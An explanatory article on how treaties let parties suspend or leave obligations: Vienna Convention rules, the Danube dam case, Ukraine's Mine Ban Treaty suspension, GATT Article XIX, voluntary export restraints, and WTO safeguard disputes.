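# Safeguard, derogation and withdrawal clauses in international agreements

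## How treaties let parties out, and what the law says when they are silent

A flexibility clause is any term of a treaty that lets a party lawfully suspend, limit or leave its obligations. Governments write such clauses into agreements on trade, human rights, borders, investment, weapons and climate, and the clauses vary widely in what they permit. A government might use one to raise a tariff on imported steel for four years, suspend the right of assembly after a coup attempt, or leave an arms treaty after giving notice. Foreign steelmakers can expect the old tariff to return, and demonstrators can expect to regain their right, though it is less certain when. The other parties to the arms treaty can expect no further performance from the state that left.

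### Six ways out

An exception defines conduct that an obligation does not cover. If a trade treaty exempts measures necessary for public health, a state can ban a poisonous import without suspending any obligation, because the treaty never required it to admit such goods. A safeguard measure is a temporary import restriction under Article XIX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty on which world trade law is based. A country may use one when imports cause serious injury to its producers. A derogation is a temporary, notified suspension of some treaty obligations during an emergency, and is usually found in human rights treaties. A waiver is a decision by the other parties, often by a vote, to release one party from an obligation for a time. Suspension is the general term for halting the performance of all or part of a treaty while the treaty stays in existence.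 Withdrawal, which many treaties call "denunciation", is a party's lawful exit from the treaty as a whole.

In *Flexibility in International Agreements*, the law professor Laurence Helfer sorts most of these mechanisms into "escape", where a party temporarily stops performing but stays in the treaty, and "exit", where it leaves. He likens both to insurance policies. We can distinguish the mechanisms further by asking whether the party ever breaches the obligation, whether the obligation revives, and whether the treaty survives for that party.

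| | Breach? | Does the obligation revive? | Does the treaty survive for that party? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exception | No; the obligation never covered the act | Nothing to revive | Yes |
| Safeguard measure | No | Yes, when the measure ends | Yes |
| Derogation | No | Yes, when the emergency ends | Yes |
| Waiver | No | Yes, when the waiver runs out | Yes |
| Suspension | No | Yes, when the ground for it ends | Yes |
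| Withdrawal | No | Only if the state rejoins | No |
| State of necessity | Yes, but with an excuse | Yes, when the peril passes | Yes |

The bottom row, included for contrast, covers the state of necessity, a defence in general international law that is available whether or not the treaty has a flexibility clause. A state that pleads necessity concedes that it did not perform its obligations. Every "no" in the breach column holds only if the party met the conditions of the clause. *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer 2012) points out that a state that does not withdraw validly but stops performing anyway is still a party, and probably in breach.

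The effect of withdrawal also depends on the number of parties. A bilateral treaty ends when either party withdraws, while a multilateral treaty normally continues among the remaining parties.

### The default rules

Most treaties deal with exit in their closing articles. In a random sample of 142 treaties that Helfer cites, 60 per cent had an exit clause, though more than half of the security agreements had none. An older count, of treaties registered with the United Nations between 1967 and 1971, found exit clauses in nearly 90 per cent. States do use these clauses, but withdrawals are concentrated in a small share of treaties. Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals among 5,416 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, all of them from 191 treaties (3.5 per cent).

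The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* of 1969 supplies the rules when a treaty has no exit clause, or when a party wants to leave on a ground the treaty does not mention. The basic rule, in Article 26, is that a treaty in force binds its parties and they must perform it in good faith. Under Article 42, a party may end, leave or suspend a treaty only under the treaty's own terms or under the convention. In the simplest cases, the treaty itself provides for exit or suspension, or all the parties agree to it after consultation. Article 54 allows exit in these cases, and Article 57 allows suspension.

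Article 56 covers treaties with no exit clause. By default, a party may not withdraw unless the parties can be shown to have meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. Even then, it must give at least twelve months' notice. The wording is a compromise, which Helfer traces to two lawyers who worked on the draft for the UN's International Law Commission. In 1957 Gerald Fitzmaurice proposed that such treaties should last until all the parties agreed to end them, with exceptions for classes such as alliances and commercial treaties. Humphrey Waldock later listed the treaties that states could leave (trade treaties, alliances and the founding charters of international organisations) and those they could not (boundary settlements, peace treaties and disarmament treaties). The drafters disagreed over the lists and fell back on the treaty's "nature", without settling what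 that meant.

North Korea tested the rule in 1997, when it tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN human rights treaty without an exit clause. The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the covenant, replied that the omission was deliberate, because the covenant's First Optional Protocol provided for withdrawal. It added that the rights belonged to the people living in the country, who could not lose them through a change of government. The UN Secretary-General reached the same result under Article 54, concluding that North Korea needed the consent of every other party, and Denmark refused. In 2000 North Korea submitted its overdue report under the covenant, apparently accepting that it had never left.

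Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention* covers material breach, meaning a repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose. In a two-party treaty, the injured party may then terminate or suspend the treaty. In a larger one, termination requires the agreement of all the other parties. A party specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender, and any innocent party may suspend it for itself if the breach radically changes every party's position, as cheating on a disarmament treaty might. These rights do not extend to provisions that protect people in humanitarian treaties, so a state may not abuse prisoners because another state has done so.

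Article 61 lets a party leave a treaty it can no longer perform because an object indispensable to the treaty, such as a dam, has permanently disappeared. If the impossibility is temporary, the party may only suspend the treaty. A party that caused the impossibility by its own breach cannot rely on it for either purpose.

Article 62, on a fundamental change of circumstances, is the one that governments in trouble invoke. Its drafters wrote it in the negative, so a party may not invoke such a change unless it passes every test. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations still to be performed. A party can never use the article to end a boundary treaty, or when its own breach caused the change.

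A party with a good ground must still follow the procedure in Article 65. It must notify the other parties in writing of what it proposes to do and why, then wait at least three months, "except in cases of special urgency". If nobody objects, it may go ahead. If any party objects, they must seek a settlement by peaceful means. If they haven't reached one within twelve months, any of them may start a conciliation procedure.

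Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, termination or withdrawal frees a party from future performance but preserves the rights and obligations that arose before it took effect. Helfer sees this rule, together with notice periods, as a deterrent to leaving a treaty in order to break its rules immediately afterwards. When Trinidad and Tobago denounced the American Convention on Human Rights in the late 1990s, the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights kept its jurisdiction over the state's conduct before the denunciation took effect.

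### A dam on the Danube

The International Court of Justice's judgment in *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997) showed how little room Article 62 leaves. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed to build two systems of locks and power plants on the Danube as a joint investment. The plant at Gabčíkovo in Czechoslovakia was to produce 720 megawatts, and the one at Nagymaros in Hungary 158. The treaty had no exit clause. Under intense criticism at home, the Hungarian government halted work at Nagymaros in May 1989 and abandoned it that October. Czechoslovakia, whose own works were nearly finished, began building a substitute that would divert the river on its own territory. On 19 May 1992 Hungary gave notice that it was ending the treaty with effect from 25 May. Czechoslovakia dammed the river in October.

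Both states had joined the Vienna Convention too late for it to govern a 1977 treaty, so the Court applied the Convention's rules as customary law. Hungary pointed to four changes: the end of communist rule in both countries, the project's shrinking profitability, new environmental knowledge and new environmental law. The Court accepted that the politics of 1977 had been relevant to the making of the treaty. But the treaty was about energy, flood control and navigation, and in the Court's view neither politics nor the economic system was tied closely enough to those aims to count as an essential basis of consent. The project might have looked less profitable in 1992 than in 1977, but the record did not show a fall in profitability large enough to transform the parties' obligations.

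The Court found that new environmental knowledge was not completely unforeseen, and that Articles 15, 19 and 20 of the treaty already gave the parties a way to take it into account. A treaty that can be adapted is therefore harder to end by arguing that circumstances have fundamentally changed. The judges held by eleven votes to four that Hungary's note had not ended the treaty.

The Court also rejected Hungary's other arguments. It said necessity can excuse a failure to perform but cannot terminate a treaty, which lies dormant until the necessity ends and the duty to perform revives. Impossibility failed partly because Hungary itself had left most of its works undone. The Court also recalled that the states drafting Article 61 had declined to extend it to serious financial difficulties. The argument based on Czechoslovakia's breach failed because Hungary had terminated on six days' notice,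 months before the diversion that put Czechoslovakia in breach. Both states had broken the treaty by the end, but it remained in force, and the Court held that each owed the other compensation unless they agreed otherwise.

Ukraine revived this argument in 2025 when it suspended the Mine Ban Treaty, the 1997 convention against antipersonnel mines. It notified the UN Secretary-General on 18 July, three days after its parliament passed the suspension law, according to the Lieber Institute's *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine's Suspension of the Ottawa Convention*. Human Rights Watch's *Ukraine Suspends Vital Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) reported that the law relied on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The foreign ministry had already argued that Russia's invasion and mass use of mines did not exist when Ukraine joined and could not have been foreseen, as quoted in Ukrainska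 Pravda's *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention* (2025). Ordinary withdrawal would not have released Ukraine during the war, because under Article 20 of the Mine Ban Treaty a state at war that gives notice stays bound until the conflict ends, as Practice Source's *Ukraine and the Future of the Ottawa Convention* stresses.

Human Rights Watch's *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025) replies that Article 62 does not apply to armed conflict, and that the parties to this treaty accepted its duties "under any circumstances". The second argument seems stronger. The Vienna Convention only leaves open questions arising from the outbreak of hostilities, which falls short of barring a state from invoking Article 62 because of war. But a promise never to use a weapon of war must cover wartime, and although the parties may well not have foreseen an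 invasion on this scale, they can hardly have failed to foresee war. Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* records that the treaty's parties concluded at a meeting in Geneva later that year that it does not permit suspension, although this was the judgment of the other members rather than of a court.

### Seven features of a clause

Seven features are enough to describe any flexibility clause and set it beside another.

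The trigger is the event or condition that must exist before a party may use the clause. It can be as demanding as Article 62, but some treaties have no trigger and let a party leave whenever it likes. Notice is the duty to tell the other parties or a named body, before or after acting. Helfer finds that the notice period for exits is usually twelve or six months. A separate duty to give reasons is much rarer. The typical notice of withdrawal runs to two or three paragraphs and gives no justification. Arms treaties are the main exception. The Mine Ban Treaty, for example, requires a full explanation.

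Review means that a body other than the invoking party examines whether the conditions were met. The Vienna Convention provides for little review by default. Hungary and Slovakia, Czechoslovakia's successor in the Danube dispute, went to court because they signed a special agreement to do so. Compensation is what the invoking party gives or loses in return, including damages it pays and trade retaliation it faces.

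A time limit sets how long a measure may last. Exit clauses don't need one, but many regulate time in other ways. Some treaties bar withdrawal for their first few years, and many investment treaties continue to protect existing investments for ten, fifteen or twenty years after they end. The floor is what a party must still respect even when the clause applies. In human rights treaties, it is the non-derogable rights, which a state may not suspend even in an emergency.

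### Who decides

The words "which it considers" can determine whether a court can effectively review a party's decision to invoke a clause. A reviewable clause might read: "Nothing in this agreement prevents a party from taking measures necessary to protect its essential security interests." A court can hear evidence on whether the measures were necessary and find that they were not. A self-judging version would refer to "measures *which it considers* necessary", leaving the invoking party to decide whether the conditions are met.

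Schill and Briese (2009), in *If the State Considers*, argue that nobody should presume a clause to be self-judging. States enter treaties to bind themselves, so a state that claims the right to decide for itself whether a clause applies needs text to support it, such as "if the state considers" or "in the state's opinion". A subject's importance to national security is not enough. They also argue that a court keeps its jurisdiction over a self-judging clause but applies a lighter test, asking whether the state invoked the clause in good faith. They would model that test on how domestic courts review officials' use of discretionary powers, mostly by enforcing procedural limits and without weighing the national interest against the value of cooperation. The court could then reject a pretext but could not replace the state's estimate of the danger with its own.

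A withdrawal clause can set strict-looking conditions and still be self-judging, meaning that the party that wants to leave decides whether the grounds for leaving exist. Under the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, a party could leave if it decided that "extraordinary events" had "jeopardized its supreme interests". It had to give notice and tell the other side what those events were.

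## GATT Article XIX and the voluntary export restraints that bypassed it

Article XIX of GATT allows safeguard measures only under conditions that outsiders can check, so a government cannot invoke it on its own opinion alone. It also requires notice and consultation, and lets injured exporting countries withdraw trade concessions of equal value. Governments notified 150 safeguard measures under it between 1950 and the end of 1994. Over the same years they protected some of their largest industries, including cars and steel, through voluntary export restraints, which the treaty did not provide for. Under such a restraint, an exporting country agrees, usually under pressure, to limit its own sales.

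### An American clause

The wording of Article XIX came from the United States. The World Trade Organization's *Article XIX Emergency Action on Imports of Particular Products*, a chapter of its guide to GATT practice, traces it to Article XI of the 1942 trade agreement between the United States and Mexico, the first detailed "escape clause". On 25 February 1947, shortly before the Geneva talks that produced GATT, President Harry Truman required such a clause in every new American trade agreement. Under his order, reproduced in the Truman Library's *Executive Order 9832*, the federal Tariff Commission would investigate complaints from industry and hold public hearings. If it found serious injury, it would recommend withdrawing the tariff cut, and the President would decide in light of the public interest.

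Truman needed Republican votes for the tariff programme. In a statement released with the order (Truman Library 1947), he welcomed the agreement of Senators Vandenberg and Millikin that the Geneva talks should go ahead. The escape clause probably helped secure that agreement. Raychaudhuri (2010), in *The Unforeseen Developments Clause in Safeguards under the WTO*, reports two standard justifications for such a bargain. The first, Helfer's insurance argument applied to trade, is that negotiators offer deeper tariff cuts if they know they can retreat. The second, the safety valve argument, is that a government under pressure is less likely to abandon the rest of the agreement if it can legally retreat a little.

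### What the article requires

Paragraph 1 of Article XIX follows the executive order closely. A country may suspend an obligation or withdraw a tariff concession if five conditions are met.

The import surge must result from both "unforeseen developments" and "the effect of the obligations incurred" under GATT, including tariff concessions. A country that never promised to cap its tariff on shoes can raise that tariff without an escape clause.

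The product must also be arriving "in such increased quantities" as to do harm. GATT's members agreed in 1948 that the increase could be relative to domestic production. If a country keeps importing 20,000 bicycles a year while its own output falls from 100,000 to 60,000, imports rise from 20 to 33 per cent of domestic production.

The imports must cause or threaten "serious injury" to domestic producers of like or directly competitive products. The article does not define serious injury, and harm to consumers from the remedy is not part of the test.

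Finally, the measure may last only "to the extent and for such time as may be necessary" to prevent or repair the injury, with no maximum duration. One delegate at the 1946 drafting conference expected measures to be short-term but conceded that the text did not require it. Canada's 1957 measure on strawberries lasted six months. The American measure on sheet glass ran from 1962 to 1974, though the United States restored parts of the concession before then.

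Paragraph 2 requires the government to give written notice "as far in advance as may be practicable" and to offer to consult the main exporters. In critical circumstances, where delay would do damage that is hard to repair, it may act provisionally and consult immediately afterwards. Governments used this exception in many cases.

If consultations fail, paragraph 3 allows the importing country to go ahead with the measure and exporting countries to suspend "substantially equivalent concessions" towards it in response. They have ninety days to act and must give thirty days' written notice. An exporting country may respond at once if the importing country skipped prior consultation and the measure threatens serious injury to the exporting country's producers. GATT's members could collectively disapprove of an excessive response, but they never did. Belgium used this procedure in 1952, after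 the United States raised its duty on hatters' fur. GATT received Belgium's notice on 22 April, and the Benelux countries suspended a concession to American exporters on 22 May.

Importing countries often tried to settle by cutting tariffs on other goods. The GATT secretariat counted 20 cases of such compensation, agreed or offered, up to 1987. Ten were in the 1950s, eight in the 1960s, and one each in the 1970s and 1980s.

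### Women's hats

The first test of Article XIX came from the United States. It gave notice that from 1 December it would withdraw its 1947 tariff concession on women's fur felt hats and hat bodies worth more than $9 and up to $24 a dozen, according to a statement to Parliament by Harold Wilson, the British trade minister (Hansard, 1950). Raychaudhuri reports that duties rose from between 25.3 and 41.8 per cent of value to between 67.8 and 73.65 per cent. France and Italy accepted compensation. Czechoslovakia complained, and GATT's members appointed a working party of eight countries, including both disputants. Lawyers call the case Hatters' Fur, although hatters' fur was the product in the separate dispute with Belgium.

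The United States attributed the surge in hat imports to a change in styles after 1947. Every member of the working party except the United States agreed that a development was unforeseen if it came after the concession and the negotiators could not reasonably have been expected to foresee it. A change in hat styles did not qualify, since hat styles always change. But the working party accepted that nobody in 1947 could have foreseen how far this change would affect competition, so it held that the condition was met.

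The Czechoslovak delegate said he could not follow the logic, according to GATT's *Summary Record of the Nineteenth Meeting* (1951). His objection had merit, because almost any surge in imports can be described as a familiar kind of event on an unusual scale, so a test based on scale will exclude very little.

The working party was even more deferential on serious injury. It thought the data were inconclusive, and called the question one of economic and social judgment with "a considerable subjective element". The United States did not have to prove serious injury conclusively. Because it was accused of a breach, it was "entitled to the benefit of any reasonable doubt", and Czechoslovakia had failed to establish that no serious injury had occurred or threatened. The complainant therefore had to prove the absence of injury or threat, using facts held mostly by the other side.

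The American delegate argued that the country using the clause should decide whether it had met the conditions, which would have made Article XIX self-judging. The Belgian chairman replied for the working party that the members as a whole could judge. That settled the principle, but by giving the United States the benefit of the doubt, the working party gave it much of what it wanted in practice. In a brief, the State Department told the delegation to avoid discussing "unforeseen developments" if it could, because Congress had just dropped the phrase from the American version of the clause.

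The Dutch delegate thought the real American motive was falling employment, and warned that governments would study the precedent in the next recession. The Danish delegate objected that the report seemed to let countries shelter uneconomic industries behind high tariffs. The members adopted the report in October 1951, with Czechoslovakia opposed, but added that the United States should keep the hat trade under review and restore the concession once the injury had passed. Truman asked the Tariff Commission to look into it. According to the WTO's *Assured Life of Tariff Concessions with regard to Article XIX*, the measure ended only in June 1956, when the concession was renegotiated.

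After that, the first condition fell out of use. According to Raychaudhuri, the American authorities stopped examining unforeseen developments, and other GATT members hardly ever complained.

### Clothes pegs and cars

Governments invoked Article XIX less often than its loose trigger would suggest. The 150 notified measures average between three and four a year. By the dates in the WTO's table, governments introduced 19 of them in the 1950s and 37 in the 1980s. The products include dried figs, frozen peas, sweet potatoes and, in two cases, American clothes pegs. Some cases were bigger, such as specialty steel, but Raychaudhuri reports that safeguard measures before 1995 affected a negligible share of world trade.

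Export restraints are harder to count because governments had no firm duty to report them. In 1981 GATT's safeguards committee agreed that members would notify measures serving the same purpose as Article XIX "to the extent possible", and the secretariat compiled lists of these "grey-area measures" several times between 1982 and 1987. Even a full count would be a poor guide to their importance. A safeguard measure covered a product from every source, while a restraint covered only one exporter, so protecting one industry could take several restraints. When the United States restricted specialty steel under Article XIX in 1983, it also concluded marketing arrangements with seven supplying countries. A single restraint could also cover a very large volume of trade, as the one on Japanese cars did.

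The table of safeguard measures shows some governments switching from Article XIX measures to export restraints. Spain restricted cheese imports under Article XIX in 1980 and replaced the measure with export restraints that December. In January 1983 the European Economic Community (EEC) set a quota on stoneware tableware entering France and Britain. The quota lasted until April, when South Korea agreed to license and limit its own exports.

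### Why importing governments preferred restraints

A voluntary export restraint could single out one exporter, but most governments thought an Article XIX safeguard could not. The article lets a country act "in respect of such product", which they read as covering the product wherever it came from. Delegates at the 1947–48 Havana trade conference agreed unanimously that safeguard measures should not discriminate. When Japan was negotiating to join GATT in 1953, some members sought a clause they could use against a single country, but failed to get it. In 1978 the EEC restricted British imports of black-and-white television sets from South Korea. Many delegations protested, and the GATT secretariat called it the only openly single-country safeguard measure in the treaty's history. The EEC dropped it in 1979 after South Korea agreed to a voluntary restraint. *Safeguards*, by Japan's trade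 ministry (METI), describes selective use as the biggest issue in the safeguard talks of the 1970s, which pitted the Europeans against developing countries and ended without agreement. It also attributes the turn to voluntary restraints to the unclear conditions of Article XIX.

Restraints also spared the importing government from having to offer formal compensation. To compensate an exporter for a tariff on shoes, a government has to cut the tariff on another product, and the producers of that product will object. METI thinks this difficulty helped push governments towards restraints. A government that refused to compensate risked retaliation. In 1985 the EEC put the damage from Canada's footwear restrictions at 58 million Canadian dollars, and proposed a one-year ban on Canadian footwear and higher duties on other Canadian goods.

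Finally, a restraint could escape notice and review. In a 1984 note, GATT's Director-General wrote that such restraints were "clearly contrary" to the existing rules, which generally prohibit export restrictions as well as import quotas. They were outside GATT only in that governments had not submitted them for examination.

### Why exporters agreed

An exporter that limits its own sales can charge more for what it still sells. Economists call the extra income scarcity profit, or quota rent.

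Suppose a country imports 100,000 cars a year at $10,000 each, and each car costs the foreign maker $9,500 to build and ship. Its government wants to cut imports to 80,000. At that volume, buyers will pay $11,000 a car. The government could impose a $1,000 tariff, or it could ask the exporting country to ship only 80,000 cars.

| | Free trade | $1,000 tariff | Export restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
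| Cars imported | 100,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Price to the buyer | $10,000 | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| Maker receives per car | $10,000 | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| Maker's total profit | $50 million | $40 million | $120 million |
| Tariff revenue | None | $80 million | None |

Buyers pay an extra $1,000 on each of the 80,000 cars under either the tariff or the restraint. The importing country's treasury collects that $80 million under the tariff, while the foreign makers collect it under the restraint. With these numbers the makers earn more than they did under free trade, so they have good reason to agree to the restraint.

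The result depends on how much profit the makers lose on the cars they no longer sell. If each car costs only $6,000 to build and ship, the makers earn a profit of $400 million under either free trade or the restraint, because the restraint's higher price exactly offsets the lost sales. The tariff would leave them with $320 million, so they would still agree to the restraint if they expected a tariff otherwise.

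### The car restraint of 1981

The second version of the example resembles what seems to have happened with Japanese cars. *International and Regional Trade Law* (Weiler, Cho and colleagues, 2016) reprints Daniel Benjamin's account of a 1999 study by the economists Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes. In May 1981, with American carmakers deep in recession, Japanese makers agreed to ship no more than 1.68 million passenger cars a year to the United States. The ceiling rose to 1.85 million in 1984 and 2.30 million in 1985, and the programme lasted until 1994.

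The ceiling on Japanese car exports to the United States had essentially no effect on prices or sales through 1983, because recession and high interest rates had depressed demand, and it had little effect in the next two years. From 1986 to 1990, it raised the price of Japanese cars for American buyers by about $1,200, or some 14 per cent. (All the dollar figures for prices and consumer losses are in 1983 dollars.) American makers raised their own prices by only about 1 per cent but sold many more cars, and their profits rose by around $2 billion a year. Consumers lost about $13 billion in total. Subtracting the extra profits leaves a net loss to the United States of about $3 billion.

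Japanese makers collected the higher prices but lost enough sales to end up no better off than under free trade. This fits poorly with the usual explanation that exporters accept restraints because scarcity raises their profits. The economists explain that the likely alternative was an American tariff, which would have cost the Japanese makers more than $11 billion between 1986 and 1990. On these estimates, the threat of a tariff mattered more than the profit from higher prices, though nobody in 1981 could have known how large either would be.

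A tariff would have protected American carmakers just as well, at no greater cost to buyers, and it would have raised revenue. But to impose one under Article XIX, Washington would have had to argue that imports, and not just the recession, were causing serious injury. The tariff would also have applied to European cars, and the exporters could have retaliated.

### Too costly, or never enforced

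One reading of this history is that governments turned to export restraints because Article XIX was too burdensome. A government that invoked it had to restrict imports from friendly suppliers as well as from the one it was worried about, and then compensate those affected. The Spanish cheese and Korean tableware cases fit this reading well, since both importers had already invoked the clause and still preferred an export restraint.

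The dates fit the compensation explanation less well. METI places the turn to restraints from the 1970s onward, by which time compensation under Article XIX had almost disappeared. If the need to compensate had driven governments away from the clause, they should have been returning to it. Governments may, however, have already moved the cases likely to bring large compensation demands into restraints, and used Article XIX only for the rest. The secretariat also found that retaliation became more common as compensation declined. Even so, restraints were in use long before the 1970s. In March 1958 the American President postponed a safeguard measure on stainless steel flatware to evaluate Japan's voluntary export limits, and turned to Article XIX only in November 1959. In December 1958 Japan also agreed to limit its exports of casual footwear to Australia, but importers there took out more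 licences for footwear from Hong Kong and elsewhere, and Australia then had to use Article XIX.

The other reading, which seems to explain more, is that governments would have used restraints anyway because nobody enforced the rules against them. Even a less demanding safeguard clause would have been more burdensome than a restraint that required no compensation, notice or review. The rules did work when somebody invoked them. In 1980 a GATT panel ruled against the EEC for suspending imports of Chilean apples after four other Southern Hemisphere suppliers had agreed to restraints. In 1988 another panel found that Japan had broken the rules by holding up the export prices of semiconductors sold to countries other than the United States. Japan argued that its measures were not legally binding, but the panel held that this made no difference.

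GATT complaints about voluntary export restraints were rare because the parties to a restraint had little reason to bring one. The importing government had asked for the restraint, and the exporter was collecting higher prices or avoiding a tariff. American car buyers bore the cost, but only governments could bring a case under GATT. The restraints survived until an agreement signed in 1994 banned them.

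## WTO safeguards since 1995 and why most failed when challenged

The *Agreement on Safeguards*, signed in 1994, banned voluntary export restraints and was meant to make safeguard measures attractive again. It took effect in 1995 with the founding of the World Trade Organization (WTO), GATT's institutional successor. In return for giving up restraints, governments could restrict imports openly for up to three years without facing retaliation. But the WTO also brought binding dispute settlement, so an exporting country could now challenge a safeguard measure and expect a ruling. Exporting countries won nearly all the cases that reached a ruling.

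### The terms of the bargain

Article 11 of the agreement forbids members to "seek, take or maintain" voluntary export restraints, whether a government acts alone or by arrangement with another. A footnote extends the ban to similar measures that protect an industry, including "export moderation" and compulsory import cartels. Governments also may not encourage companies to make such deals privately. Most existing restraints had to end within four years. The one listed exception, Europe's arrangement with Japan on cars and light trucks, could last until the end of 1999.

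Under Article 8 of the Agreement on Safeguards, exporting countries may retaliate if talks on compensation fail after 30 days, as they could under Article XIX. However, they may not do so in the measure's first three years if imports have risen in absolute terms and the measure conforms to the agreement. A country whose imports have grown only as a share of shrinking domestic output gets no such protection. Whether a measure conforms is usually in dispute, and it may have been in place for well over a year by the time a panel rules.

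The procedure is much more demanding than under Article XIX alone. National authorities must investigate, hear importers and exporters, and publish a report with reasoned conclusions on every relevant issue of fact and law. The government must notify the WTO's Committee on Safeguards when it opens the investigation, when it finds injury and when it decides to act. In critical circumstances it can impose provisional measures, but only on a preliminary finding and for at most 200 days. These should be tariffs, which the government refunds if the full investigation finds no injury from imports.

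A full measure may last four years. The government can extend it to a total of eight if it is still necessary and the industry is adjusting, and developing countries get up to two years more. The government must relax any measure planned for longer than a year at regular intervals. After a measure ends, the government normally cannot apply another to the same product for as long as the first one lasted, and for at least two years. The agreement also settled the old dispute over selectivity, at least in principle, by requiring measures to apply to imports from every source. Developing countries that supply only a small share of imports are exempt. An importer may also reduce the quota shares of the fastest-growing exporters under the Committee's supervision, but not if it is acting only on a threat of injury.

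### Where the measures fell

A WTO dispute goes first to a panel, usually of three people. Until 2019 either side could then appeal to the Appellate Body, a standing tribunal of seven. *United States*, Grossman and Sykes's study of the 2002 steel dispute, traces the tests that the Appellate Body developed in its early safeguard cases.

The Agreement on Safeguards does not mention unforeseen developments, a condition in GATT Article XIX that members had long ignored. When the European Community challenged South Korea's restrictions on dairy products, the panel concluded that the condition no longer applied. The Appellate Body reversed that finding in 1999, along with a similar one in a case about Argentina's restrictions on footwear. It held that Article XIX and the new agreement apply together, and that a treaty may not be interpreted in a way that leaves a whole clause without effect. In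 2001, in a case about US restrictions on lamb, it added that a government must demonstrate the unforeseen developments before it acts. The US International Trade Commission had not looked for any because US law did not require it to.

Argentina had also measured the growth of footwear imports over five years. The Appellate Body required growth that was "recent enough, sudden enough, sharp enough, and significant enough" to cause serious injury, but it did not set a numerical threshold for any of these criteria.

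Most trouble came from the non-attribution rule, which forbids an authority to blame imports for injury that something else caused. In the American case on wheat gluten, a protein used in baking, imports had risen by 38 per cent over five years while American producers expanded their capacity by 68 per cent. Plants then ran well below capacity and profits fell. The Appellate Body noted that the rate of use would have fallen only modestly without the new capacity, and found that the US International Trade Commission had not separated the effects of overbuilding from those of imports. The United States objected that producers had built much of the capacity before the surge, expecting sales that imports then took. The objection is reasonable, since imports can leave a factory idle. The Appellate Body replied that what mattered was when the extra capacity affected the industry, not when it was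 built.

In the lamb case, the commission had considered six possible causes besides imports, including the end of a wool subsidy and the overfeeding of lambs. In the line pipe case, about steel pipe for carrying oil and gas, it had weighed a fall in drilling and judged imports the more important cause. The Appellate Body rejected both analyses for lack of a reasoned explanation, calling the key passage on line pipe "a mere assertion". It declined to prescribe a method, so authorities were left without a model of an adequate explanation.

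### Steel, 2002 to 2003

In June 2001 the US Trade Representative asked the commission to investigate steel imports. The commission divided the sector into 27 industries. It found injury or a threat of injury in eight, split three to three on four, and rejected the case for protection in the other 15. President George W. Bush then imposed ten safeguard measures from 20 March 2002, with tariffs of 8 to 30 per cent and a quota on steel slab. They were to last about three years, roughly the period in which exporters may not retaliate. Canada, Mexico, Israel and Jordan, which had trade agreements with the United States, were largely exempt.

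Eight WTO members complained, including the European Community, Japan and China. This time the United States had asked the commission for a supplementary report on unforeseen developments. The report cited the Asian financial crisis, the fall in steel demand after the Soviet Union broke up, strong American demand and the rising dollar. In July 2003 the panel accepted that the Asian crisis could qualify, because it came after the United States had last negotiated its steel tariffs. But it found that the commission had not shown how these events increased imports of each product the tariffs protected.

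The panel also found fault with the evidence on import growth and causation, and with a lack of "parallelism". The commission had counted imports from the exempt countries when it assessed the injury, so it needed to show that the imports facing tariffs had caused serious injury by themselves. The panel ruled against all ten measures, and the Appellate Body upheld most of the ruling in November.

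The European Community had prepared extra duties on about $2.2 billion of American exports, including Florida citrus products, that it could impose once the ruling became final. On 4 December 2003 Bush lifted the tariffs, saying they had achieved their purpose. WTO members adopted the ruling six days later.

American steelmakers had received just under 21 months of protection, and the United States paid no formal compensation for it. *Appeals after the Appellate Body* explains that WTO remedies apply only to the future, so a member that removes an unlawful measure in time owes nothing for the time it was in force. Review shortened the protection by more than a year, but a government that expects to lose can still give an industry relief while the litigation lasts, which may largely meet its political aims.

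### Fifteen rulings

If joint complaints count once, WTO panels ruled on fifteen measures under the safeguard rules between 1999 and 2022.

| Result | Number | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of the safeguard rules | 13 | United States (wheat gluten, lamb, line pipe, steel, washing machines); Argentina (footwear, preserved peaches); South Korea (dairy); Chile (farm products); Dominican Republic (polypropylene bags); Ukraine (cars); India (steel); EU (steel) |
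| Not a safeguard measure | 1 | Indonesia (coated steel) |
| Complaint rejected | 1 | United States (solar panels) |

Indonesia had never promised to cap its tariff on the steel in question, so the safeguard rules did not apply, but it still lost the case because it had discriminated between supplying countries.

The table overstates the risk of using a safeguard measure, because most measures never reach a panel and exporters presumably challenge the ones they expect to defeat. Findings of breach also vary widely. In February 2022 a panel upheld several of South Korea's claims against the American measure on washing machines, but the measure stayed in force until it expired a year later. In April 2022 another panel faulted the EU's steel measure on unforeseen developments and on its finding that serious injury was threatened, but rejected many of Türkiye's other claims. The European Commission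 rewrote its reasoning and kept the restrictions.

The solar case (DS562) is the only outright win for a government defending a safeguard measure. The United States imposed a 30 per cent tariff on solar panels in 2018. China challenged the tariff, and the panel rejected all of China's claims in September 2021. The commission had again written a supplementary report on unforeseen developments, citing Chinese industrial policies that had expanded capacity and producers' shifts of output between countries to escape earlier American duties. The panel found this sufficient. *Unforeseen Developments Before and After US* objects that the ruling arguably set a new standard which invites abuse. China appealed, but the Appellate Body had already stopped working, so the decision never became binding.

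### Impossible tests or poor reports

Alan Sykes, the law professor who co-wrote the steel study, thinks the tests themselves are at fault. In *The Safeguards Mess*, Sykes (2003) argued that governments using safeguards faced a "near certainty" of losing if challenged. In *The Persistent Puzzles of Safeguards*, Sykes (2004) called the non-attribution test logically impossible to satisfy.

He argues that the quantity of imports is an outcome of supply and demand and so cannot be a cause of anything. Suppose a country uses 100 tonnes of steel a year, 80 from its own mills and 20 from foreign ones. If energy costs at home rise, domestic output might fall to 60 and imports rise to 40 to fill the gap. The same shift might happen if foreign mills find a cheaper process, but only this second change starts abroad. The Appellate Body treated a rise in imports that coincides with an industry's decline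 as the normal sign of causation, which would mean attributing the decline to imports in both cases.

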